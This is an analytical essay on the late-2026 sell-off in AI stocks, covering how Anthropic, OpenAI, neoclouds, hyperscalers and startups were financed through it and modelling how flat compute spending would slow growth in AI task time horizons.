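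Howell, Lerner, Nanda and Townsend (2020), in *Financial Distancing*, found that early-stage venture investment fell by 38% in the first two months after Covid-19 reached the United States, while late-stage investment changed little. They also examined patents from 1976 to 2017 and found that, in recessions, patents from venture-backed startups were cited less, were less original and drew less on basic science.

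The Covid contraction was very short and 2021 was a record year for venture capital, so the 38% measures how quickly investors retreat but not how long they stay away. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, because researchers publish much of it or keep it secret. The larger point about early-stage companies is probably still sound, and the research most at risk in a downturn may be at companies too small to count as frontier labs.

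### Losses that spread through a shared investor

A startup can lose funding because of trouble at its investors' other companies, even those in a different industry. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, studied startups outside information technology at the end of the internet bubble. Those whose venture investors had backed many internet companies suffered a significantly larger drop in their chances of raising another round than those whose investors had backed few.

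A medical startup's investor, for example, might have lost so much on online pet shops that it couldn't raise a new fund. Other investors would not necessarily step in, because they knew less about the startup and might wonder why its backer had stopped funding it. Townsend tried to rule out the possibility that internet investors had chosen weaker medical startups, but no study of this kind can rule it out completely.

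Losses could spread in this way through several AI investors. Nvidia and the hyperscalers own stakes in many AI companies, including competing labs. If one large investment failed, the investor might cut its support for a healthy lab, or it might concentrate its remaining money on the lab it most wanted to save. The venture data are not much help here, because a chipmaker that needs customers has different reasons to keep funding a lab than a venture fund that needs to return money to its own investors.

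### Where the researchers go

Employees also have to decide whether to trust a company's funding. Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2020), in *Flight to Safety*, used data from AngelList Talent, a job site for startups and other technology companies. In the Covid downturn, the same people began to search for larger employers than before. Early-stage startups lost applications relative to more established companies, mainly from stronger candidates.

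A startup with money in the bank may still find it harder to do research in a downturn because fewer people apply to work there. It can offer higher pay to attract them, but then its money runs out sooner. Layoffs at other companies can make up for some of the lost applications, as they may have done for Google after the dot-com crash.

The study uses data from one website during a few months of a sudden, frightening downturn, and people may behave differently in a slower one. It is also about early-stage startups, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are now huge employers that an AI researcher might consider safer than most of the companies on AngelList. But if investors lost faith in AI specifically, researchers would have an obvious reason to prefer a company with another source of income, such as Google.

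The Great Depression shows a similar shift over a longer period. Many American inventors in the 1920s worked independently and depended on local money. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2023) compares patents in places that the crisis hit hard with patents in places it hit less hard. Independent inventors in the harder-hit places produced far fewer patents, and the decline lasted long after the crisis. It was largest among young and inexperienced inventors, and among lower-quality patents.

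Large companies in those places produced more patents, partly because inventors went to work for them. The Depression therefore destroyed less inventive work than the decline in independent invention alone would suggest, but it left more of that work in large companies' control. Companies had already been taking over from independent inventors before 1929, so the crisis sped up an existing trend. AI researchers who leave a failing lab might also move to large companies, but they would need an employer with spare compute, whereas a 1930s inventor could take most of what he needed with him in his head.

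### Research that runs on chips

Compute and infrastructure account for about 77% of the costs in OpenAI's forecast to 2030. Some of that compute serves customers, so compute's share of research costs alone could differ, but the company expects to spend far more on compute than on people.

This undermines the original argument for doing research in a recession, which relied on workers having little else to do. If research uses produced goods instead, theory predicts that research will fall in recessions, as Barlevy notes. A million-dollar machine uses up a million dollars' worth of other goods in good times and bad, while the profits from research are lower in bad times. Economists mostly dismissed this as an explanation of ordinary R&D because researchers' wages cost more than their equipment, but that reason no longer applies to a frontier lab.

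Chips differ from most laboratory equipment because a lab can also use many of them to serve customers. Suppose a lab has a long contract for 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for customers and 40,000 for research. If investors refuse to give it more money while customers still want more than it can supply, the lab could move 20,000 chips from research to paying work. This would halve its research compute without changing its total compute.

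If the investors stay but customers cut their use by a third, 20,000 chips are freed, and the lab could use them to increase its research compute by half. It would have to keep paying for them with less revenue, so the increase might not last long. But a mild recession could leave a well-funded lab doing more research for a while, which one would not expect from ordinary R&D figures. Such a lab would also benefit from cheap chips on the rental market, which a lab that had run out of cash could not rent.

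Frontier labs are also far larger than the companies in these studies. The leading young companies in Brown and Petersen's data each raised a little over $1 billion on average from the stock market, while OpenAI's March 2026 round was for $122 billion. Averages across thousands of companies show which kinds of companies are generally vulnerable, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a single funding round that closes just before a crash could matter more to the pace of research than any of the average effects. Amazon's bond sale in 2000 closed a month before the crash.

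## Who has been hit since AI stocks began to fall in October 2026?

Unlike Amazon in 2000, Anthropic raised its money after prices had begun to fall, closing its record share sale on 20 November 2026, six weeks into the sell-off in AI stocks. On 4 December, it was still unclear whether the fall was over. Share prices had dropped at nearly every company connected with AI, but far fewer had struggled to raise money, and there was little sign that the big buyers of compute were spending less.

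### From the October record to 4 December

The Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October and began to fall soon afterwards, according to a Reuters report in CNA (2026). Long-term interest rates had just reached their highest level since 2002. In mid-October, alarm over CoreWeave's bonds pushed AI stocks down around the world. They fell again at the end of the month after weak results from Google, Amazon and Intel, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026). Investors had begun to doubt that the trillions spent on data centres and chips would pay off quickly.

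On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and voters in several states backed limits on new data centres. Share prices rose the next day, but by midday on 5 November the Nasdaq was down 5.2%, as investors realised how much slower and more expensive construction might become. It was the index's biggest fall since April 2025, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026).

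Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and quickly returned, which unsettled investors further. By 20 November the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in six weeks, according to an AFP analysis in The Standard (2026). Huang's return set off a one-day rally, but prices fell again on 24 November and on 25 November, when the government proposed new tariffs and official figures showed that inflation had risen. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest companies on that exchange, briefly stood 20% below its record. It then recovered, and the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025.

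The recovery lasted until 4 December, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI's revenue shortfall. The Nasdaq fell 2.4% that day and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to close at 7,297, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The S&P 500 was then about 7% below its October record. It had been 11.6% below on 20 November, according to Fakti.bg (2026), citing the *Journal*.

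Market commentators disagree about the main cause of the sell-off. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, blamed all of it on fears that AI would earn less than investors had hoped, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Investing News Network put more weight on the rising cost of financing construction than on doubts about demand.

Interest rates explain the start of the fall better than its later stages. The yield on ten-year government bonds was 5.02% on 4 December, lower than when the fall began, though investors still saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its main rate the following week. Until December there was also little evidence of weak demand for AI. OpenAI's shortfall was a sign of it, but Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% to a record on the day it was reported. If investors had concluded that customers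 wanted less AI, they would probably have sold Anthropic's shares too.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, and at a higher price. On 17 November it expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million.

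The public paid $93.5 billion for shares, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion at the same price. Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees, more than the $95 billion it had raised in the first half of the year.

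The $26 billion came from companies that sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so part of it may return to them as orders. But the public sale would have been enormous even without it. Anthropic also had less competition for investors' money, because other companies had put off their listings due to the unsettled market.

The sell-off may still have lowered the price of Anthropic's shares. In one week of October, some investors cut their estimate of the company's value from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). If Anthropic sold its shares at roughly the lower valuation, it would have raised about a third more by selling the same number at the higher valuation. But the cut can't be attributed entirely to the sell-off, because Anthropic had also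 shown investors some of its accounts that week.

After the sale, the share price reached $115.10 on 19 November, the first day of trading, and fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. It closed at $126 on 4 December, which valued the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). The same shares would have raised 11% less at the November low and about 50% more at the December price.

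Anthropic was not short of money before the sale either. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Together these equaled 93% of everything the company had raised since its founding. Most of its widely reported $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge. As the company's value rose, it had to record a higher value for securities that investors could convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months.

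Anthropic's operating result, which leaves out charges of this kind, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to computing power that the company bought at short notice, paying extra because customers wanted more than it could supply. In an ordinary downturn, companies lose money because demand falls.

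Anthropic needs so much capital because it has promised to buy $895.4 billion of compute, according to its amended filing. It has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. It will also pay SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The SpaceX contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. In the first half of the year, the company spent about $1.5 billion a month on all its computing.

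The cash from June and the proceeds of the sale total roughly $250 billion, a little over a quarter of these commitments. Customers or lenders will have to provide the rest. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be smaller.

Revenue is still growing fast, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. Anthropic has acknowledged that it may need to borrow. Credit-rating agencies were likely to rate its debt just below investment grade, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026), so lenders would charge it more than they charge Microsoft or Alphabet. The share sale has given Anthropic a good deal of time before this matters, but it would matter sooner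 if revenue stopped growing while the contracts took effect.

### OpenAI's funding round

OpenAI tried to raise money in the same weeks and got much less. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early November it had lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had secured $11 billion. Some large investors had shown little interest. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were to lead the round, and OpenAI planned to ask wealthy individuals and family offices (firms that manage one family's fortune) for the rest.

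OpenAI had raised $15 billion, half its original target, by 12 November, according to a CNBC report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. On 4 December it was still trying to reach $20 billion. All these figures come from press reports, most based on unnamed sources.

The $1.25 trillion valuation was 47% higher than OpenAI's valuation in March, so this was not a down round. The company could perhaps have raised the full $30 billion by accepting a lower price. The shortfall therefore shows that investors were unwilling to pay OpenAI's asking price, which is weaker evidence of a funding contraction than a refusal to invest at any price would be.

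The missing money also matters little for now, since OpenAI expected the cash from its March round to last until 2028. But even $20 billion would cover only about four months of OpenAI's average need for outside money until 2030, according to its forecast.

Anthropic raised nearly eight times as much from its share sale as OpenAI had raised by mid-November. Investors were evidently still willing to put huge sums into a frontier lab, but not every lab could raise money on the terms it wanted. OpenAI could have reached more investors by listing its shares, but Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would be unwise "given everything happening with safety".

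Two of OpenAI's largest backers also became less dependable. SoftBank has invested about $65 billion in OpenAI. Its shares had lost more than 40% in 2026 by 25 November, including 14% in one day, so selling new shares to raise more for OpenAI would now be expensive. Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment never became a binding contract, according to *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026). Nvidia instead put $30 billion into the March round.

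### Two incompatible figures for OpenAI's revenue

The *Journal* reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months earlier. The shortfall it reported implies an end-of-year target of about $62 billion. But on 29 September Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, had reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. If both reports were right and measured the same thing, OpenAI had passed its target in September and then lost more than a quarter of its revenue, which contradicts the *Journal*'s report that the run rate barely changed over those two months.

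OpenAI's third-quarter revenue suggests that a run rate of $50 billion at the end of September is more plausible than one of $70 billion. Press reports put that revenue at about $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion in the second quarter. A $70 billion run rate means sales of about $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. Monthly sales would have had to fall below their second-quarter average and then almost triple. A $50 billion run rate means about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in the two months before, which is a steep but believable rise.

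The lower figure therefore seems more likely to be what customers were paying. Axios's sources may have used a broader measure, such as one including signed contracts that had not yet started. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't confirm this. Its spokesperson responded to the *Journal*'s report by saying that the run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast. Both claims could be true even if a stall began in October.

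The stall would barely affect OpenAI's results for 2026. At a run rate of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and about $35 billion in the whole year, close to the $36 billion it forecast. The forecast is harder to meet from 2027 to 2029, when revenue has to average about $150 billion a year, three times the current run rate. Two flat months are too few to show whether OpenAI can reach that. According to *Nvidia-Aktie*, OpenAI had announced no cut in its infrastructure spending.

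### Which shares fell with OpenAI

*KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) argues that the companies most dependent on OpenAI lost most on 4 December.

| Company | Share price on 4 December | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12.2% | Rents it computing power |
| Oracle | −9.4% | Builds data centres for it; by some estimates, OpenAI accounts for about half of its order book |
| AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia | about −8% each | Sell chips for the data centres |
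| Microsoft | −3.7% | Part-owner and cloud supplier |
| Alphabet | −2.2% | Owns a rival lab and supplies Anthropic |
| Amazon | −1.7% | Has large contracts with Anthropic |
| Meta | −0.3% | Builds data centres mainly for its own use |
| Anthropic | +4.1% | Direct rival |

The order fits the argument, but AI stocks had fallen in a similar order on 5 November, when the news was about elections. AMD was down 14% during the day, CoreWeave 9%, Nvidia 8% and Microsoft 2.8%. Chipmakers and indebted companies tend to fall furthest whenever investors worry about AI. Nvidia also had a separate problem on 4 December, because investors had learned that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. Anthropic's rise and Meta's tiny fall are better evidence that investors were singling out OpenAI. Meta had lost 3.4% on 5 November.

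### Neoclouds

Borrowing terms changed most clearly at CoreWeave, where the yield on bonds due in 2031 had reached almost 18% by 25 November. A bond pays fixed amounts, so its yield rises when its price falls. For example, a five-year bond that pays 9% a year on its face value yields 18% if it sells for about 72 cents on the dollar.

CoreWeave's payments on its existing fixed-rate bonds stay the same, but the yield indicates what investors would demand to buy new ones. At 18%, borrowing $5 billion would cost $900 million a year in interest. A neocloud could hardly earn enough from renting out chips to pay that, especially when the chips may be out of date within a few years.

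CoreWeave told investors in November that it would not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and would borrow against its customers' contracts instead. On 30 November its banks began selling a loan backed by a contract with Meta. The loan will probably get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's own debt, because lenders are relying mainly on Meta to keep paying its rent.

This method works best for data centres with rich tenants. Lenders would presumably be more cautious about a tenant that, like OpenAI, needs outside money to pay its rent. The method may also make CoreWeave's ordinary bonds riskier, because income from its safest contracts goes first to the lenders with claims on those contracts.

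So CoreWeave can no longer get one kind of borrowing at a price it will accept, but it may not have borrowed less overall. Its fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, will give the first full account of its borrowing. Shares in other neoclouds also fell. On 25 November Nebius lost more than 10%, and IREN, Applied Digital and Core Scientific lost between 6.9% and 10.8%. These falls don't show how much any of the four companies could still borrow.

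Banks paused one large loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre days after the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. They presumably did so because they worried that the chips would not arrive, rather than because they had lost faith in AI.

Outsiders can't easily tell who would lose money if a neocloud defaulted. The European Central Bank warned in a recent report, quoted by AFP, that AI-related debt is opaque and that "mutual commitments and interlinked ownerships" among AI companies make the problem worse. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in CoreWeave, sells it chips and has promised to buy its unsold capacity.

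### Hyperscalers and their suppliers

No hyperscaler appears to have cut its published capex plans by 4 December. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, wrote on 5 November that the big technology companies should still easily spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. But he now expected growth in spending to peak in 2027, rather than in 2028 or 2029 as he had before.

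Ives also estimated that companies would abandon at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. He blamed politics, especially in Texas, rather than a lack of money. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was now considering building abroad. A company that moves a data centre from Texas to another country may spend just as much on it, so American construction could slow while the global supply of compute keeps growing.

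Ives's forecast and McCormick's remarks date from the first days after the election, before the worst of the November sell-off. Technology companies usually announce most of their spending plans for the new year when they report fourth-quarter results in late January or early February. Until then, claims about whether the sell-off has reduced 2027 capex are mostly guesses.

These companies have already changed how they pay for construction. In late October, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. A low share price therefore means Meta gets less money for the shares it sells, much as it does for a lab that depends on investors.

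Insurance against a default by Alphabet, Oracle, SpaceX or CoreWeave also reached record prices in November. A record can still be a low price for a company that lenders consider very safe, and Alphabet is in a much stronger position than CoreWeave. On 25 November Alphabet's shares were about 35% below their mid-year level. There is no sign that Alphabet has cut Google DeepMind's budget in response, but the company doesn't report that budget separately.

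Orders for equipment held up at least until late November. Dell, which makes servers for AI data centres, raised its revenue and profit forecasts for the third time in 2026, yet its shares fell 5.7% on 25 November. Its rival HPE also raised its revenue forecast, and its shares fell 16.3% in a day. By then an index of chipmakers' shares had dropped more than 43% from its June record, so investors had started to sell chip stocks well before October.

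Dell's and HPE's forecasts mostly reflect orders that customers had already placed or planned. Data-centre owners order equipment months in advance, so even if they had decided in November to build less, sales would probably hold up for a while. In the telecom bust, equipment suppliers suffered most once their customers stopped ordering.

### Startups

The latest full figures for venture capital end just before the sell-off. Companies worldwide raised $159 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 25% less than in the second, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). AI companies received $102 billion of that. Crunchbase compiled the data on 2 October, four days before the Nasdaq's record high, so the fall in share prices can't have caused the drop.

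The drop was probably not a funding contraction at all. The second-quarter total must have been about $212 billion, and it included Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. Without that round, funding would have risen from $147 billion to $159 billion. (If Crunchbase counted the $15 billion that investors had committed earlier in another quarter, funding was about flat.)

Money was spreading to more companies before the sell-off. A record 27 raised at least $1 billion each in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second. Half of all the money went to companies founded since 2022. The data company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence raised the largest rounds, at $5 billion each. Many of the strongest young companies therefore had plenty of cash when the sell-off began, and may not need to raise more until 2027 or 2028 unless they spend it very quickly.

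Startups that had planned to raise money this winter are in a worse position. Several companies postponed listings in October, which may leave the backers of venture funds with less to reinvest. In 2000, internet companies had about six months after the peak to raise money. If the same is true now, startups have until about April 2027, though one earlier bust is weak evidence for the timing.

Crunchbase and PitchBook-NVCA normally publish fourth-quarter venture funding figures in January. Those figures may still be hard to interpret, because investors often agree on a round weeks or months before a company announces it, and OpenAI's round alone could make the total much larger.

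There also seems to be no reliable count yet of layoffs or closures at AI startups since October, and a December count would probably be low. A startup that raised 18 months of cash in July 2026 can pay its staff until early 2028, so any closures caused by the sell-off may come long after share prices have recovered or fallen further.

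## How much would frontier AI slow if spending on compute stopped growing?

By early December 2026 the sell-off had not visibly reduced the big buyers' spending on compute, but a longer downturn could. If global spending on AI chips stopped growing, the most capable systems would probably improve at half to two-thirds of their earlier pace for the first two years. This estimate depends on a model of how compute turns into capability, and the model leaves out the possibility that AI will soon do much of the research itself.

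### From money to capability

Cloud companies spend money on chips and data centres, which add to the installed compute available to AI developers once the chips are running. A frontier lab owns or rents part of this compute and divides it between serving customers, running experiments and training the models it will release. Experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. A new model's capability depends on how much compute the lab trains it with and how good the algorithms are.

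Experiments take most of the research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Those runs are also small compared with the labs' budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute for a current frontier run at about $500 million, and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A lab that ran short of money could therefore protect its next big model by cutting experiments. The model would come out on time, but a year or two later the lab would lack the better algorithms those experiments would have found.

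Compute grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Since 2023, the performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year. Dividing one by the other gives growth in spending of about 68% a year, close to the 70% a year at which the hyperscalers have raised their capex. Better chips thus account for a little over two-fifths of the growth in new compute, and higher spending for the rest. (Growth rates multiply, so these shares come from their logarithms.)

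Growth in frontier training compute has come mostly from higher spending. The compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while their cost has grown 3.5-fold a year, so better chips explain only about a quarter of the increase in compute.

Chips also improve unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Its 90% confidence interval for the average annual increase runs from 36% to 66%, but it uses a more cautious 30% for longer periods. The effect of a two-year downturn could therefore vary considerably depending on whether a new generation of chips arrived during it.

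### Flat spending still adds compute

Suppose the world has 100 units of installed compute at the end of a year in which companies added 60. The stock started that year at 40, so it grew by a factor of 2.5. The next year, companies spend the same amount and each dollar buys 30% more compute, so they add 78 units and the stock reaches 178. If the same happens the year after, they add about 101 and the stock reaches 279. Annual growth has slowed from a factor of 2.5 to 1.8 and then 1.6, but compute has still nearly tripled in two years without any increase in spending.

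If spending stayed flat for many years, growth would keep falling towards 1.3 times a year, the rate at which chips improve. If spending halved instead, the stock of compute would reach 139 and then 190. Even after a severe cut, the world's compute would keep growing as long as companies kept buying some chips.

The example leaves out old chips that owners switch off. These matter little at first because most of the stock is new after years of rapid growth. In the past, a generation of Nvidia chips made up less than half of all Nvidia compute about four years after its introduction, according to Epoch AI. With flat spending, old chips would make up a larger share for longer, and replacing them would take more of each year's budget.

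A lab that rents compute is worse off than this example suggests. A company that buys chips adds them to the ones it already owns, but rent pays for only one year's use. If a lab's annual rent stayed the same, its compute would grow only as fast as compute became cheaper, perhaps by 30% to 50% a year. Even that growth might be delayed if long-term contracts lock the lab into old prices. Rents also don't always follow chip prices. They rose by about 30% in early 2026, although a downturn would probably push them down. Flat spending would therefore slow an investor-financed lab sooner than it would slow Google, which owns its chips.

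A lab that still had money could expand its compute faster than the world's total grew by renting chips that other companies now use. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped labs probably had less than half. In an Epoch AI scenario, two labs with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Renting could therefore keep a rich lab's compute growing quickly for a few years after construction slowed, but it wouldn't help a lab that couldn't afford it.

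### Orders already placed

Chips also keep arriving for a while after spending falls. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so many of those due to open in 2027 and 2028 were already under construction or on order in 2026. In an online exchange with a reader, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that past investment has "baked in" a lot of compute growth, and that a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to have an effect, by which time further advances might have attracted new money. The reader had expected a crash to start a spiral in which lower investment and weaker models reinforced each other, but now thought this less likely.

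Two years is probably near the upper end, though. The building takes longest, but the chips are most of the cost and are installed last. Epoch AI assumes a lag of only one or two quarters between the sale of a chip and its use. A cloud company that lost access to loans could finish a building and leave half of it empty, which would slow compute growth within months. Contracts with chipmakers limit how quickly companies can cut their chip purchases, but a chipmaker may rather postpone an order than bankrupt a large customer.

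### A model of compute and time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew at almost the same rate.

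Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the compute used for training (C) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (A). If better algorithms let a lab reach the same capability with a third of the compute, A has tripled. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

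Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate rises when the numerator grows faster than the denominator and falls when it grows more slowly. The rate therefore settles where the two grow equally fast, which is at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

The rest is short. If experiments and training each take a constant share of a lab's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) times that rate. Because time horizons and compute both grew steadily in the past, each 1% increase in effective compute must have lengthened the time horizon by a constant percentage, γ. Therefore:

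growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The growth of compute is the only variable on the right-hand side, so halving it halves the growth of the time horizon. Growth here means doublings per year, so it halves when a lab goes from quadrupling its compute each year (two doublings) to doubling it (one).

Whitfill and colleagues assume that chips, rather than researchers' time, limit algorithmic progress, but they also tried a version of the model in which both do. In that version, if OpenAI's staff kept growing by 60% a year while compute growth halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Hiring would probably slow in a downturn too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

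The evidence for the model is limited. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially for six years, but so did the labs' revenue and staff, and a shared trend can't show which caused which. The paper therefore looks at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained by nearly the same methods with very different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

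Across 30 data points, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The test also covers only half of the argument, because it measures the effect of training compute when algorithms stay the same, not whether fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress. If λ/β is 0.95, an estimate the paper uses, the effect of experiments on algorithms produces almost half of all progress.

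Recent progress hasn't followed the rule year by year either. Sales of new compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and only 2.5-fold a year after that, according to Epoch AI, yet progress didn't slow. The top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that technique improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's compute was still growing about fourfold a year, so this is only a partial counterexample. But one new technique can evidently outweigh a change in the world's compute growth for a year or two.

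### How long the delay would be

Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and this time horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fourfold a year. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away, so later models would reach it in 13.5 months. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, the doubling time would become eight months and the same progress would take 27 months.

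The table applies the same rule to the earlier example of installed compute. It assumes that the doubling time is four months when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the labs' research compute grows at the same rate as the world's stock.

| Spending on new chips | Extra performance per dollar each year | Compute growth in years one and two | Time to go from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
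| Grows as before | Not needed | 2.5 times, 2.5 times | 13.5 months |
| Stays flat | 49% | 1.9 times, 1.7 times | 21 months |
| Stays flat | 30% | 1.8 times, 1.6 times | 24 months |
| Stays flat | None | 1.6 times, 1.4 times | 36 months |
| Halves, then stays flat | 30% | 1.4 times, 1.4 times | 40 months |

With flat spending and chips that improve by 30% a year, AI becomes able to do one-month tasks about ten months late. The table's lower rows are probably too pessimistic, because they apply the proportional rule immediately. The rule describes algorithmic progress after it has settled at its new growth rate, which takes longer when compute is growing slowly. The table also leaves out data centres already under construction.

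A temporary freeze would cause a delay shorter than the freeze itself. If spending stayed flat for two years while chips improved by 30% a year, total compute would be about ten and a half months behind its old path when the freeze ended. The gap would then widen towards 17 months even if new compute grew 2.5 times a year again, because that growth would start from a lower base. Investors could make up some of the delay if they came back with more money than before, as they did after 2023.

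Whitfill and colleagues report a much longer delay. In their forecast, AI completes one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the past trend would suggest, and with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. When the researchers allowed for the flattening they had seen among the largest models, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

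But this forecast is based on OpenAI's 2025 spending plan, not on a downturn. The company expected its compute to keep growing quickly until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The researchers assumed that the slow growth of 2029–30 would continue indefinitely, which explains much of the seven years.

OpenAI has changed its plans repeatedly since then. In November 2025 Altman was defending $1.4 trillion of commitments. By February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*. By July the plan had risen to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The seven-year figure is therefore out of date as a forecast, but it still illustrates how the model works.

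The newer plan still implies a slowdown. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and $856 billion over the five years to 2030, its spending has to grow by about 65% a year after 2026. If each dollar also buys 30% to 49% more compute each year, OpenAI's compute would multiply by 2.1 to 2.5 a year, compared with about four in 2024 and 2025. On the proportional rule, its progress would fall to between 55% and 65% of its recent pace even without a downturn. Epoch AI expects something similar for the leading labs in general. Once they have taken over most of the chips that others now use, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's AI capex more than doubled annually, from a base near $1 trillion. So part of any slowdown in the late 2020s would have happened without a downturn, though people could easily blame a downturn for all of it.

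### Could better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

How much a shortage of chips would slow AI depends partly on how quickly algorithms improve. Estimates of how much algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). If training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth accounts for about 59% of the increase in effective compute under the low estimate and 28% under the high one.

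*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a middle case. It estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, with a factor of 2.5 coming from growth in hardware investment. If investment stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow fourfold a year, doubling about 60% as often as before.

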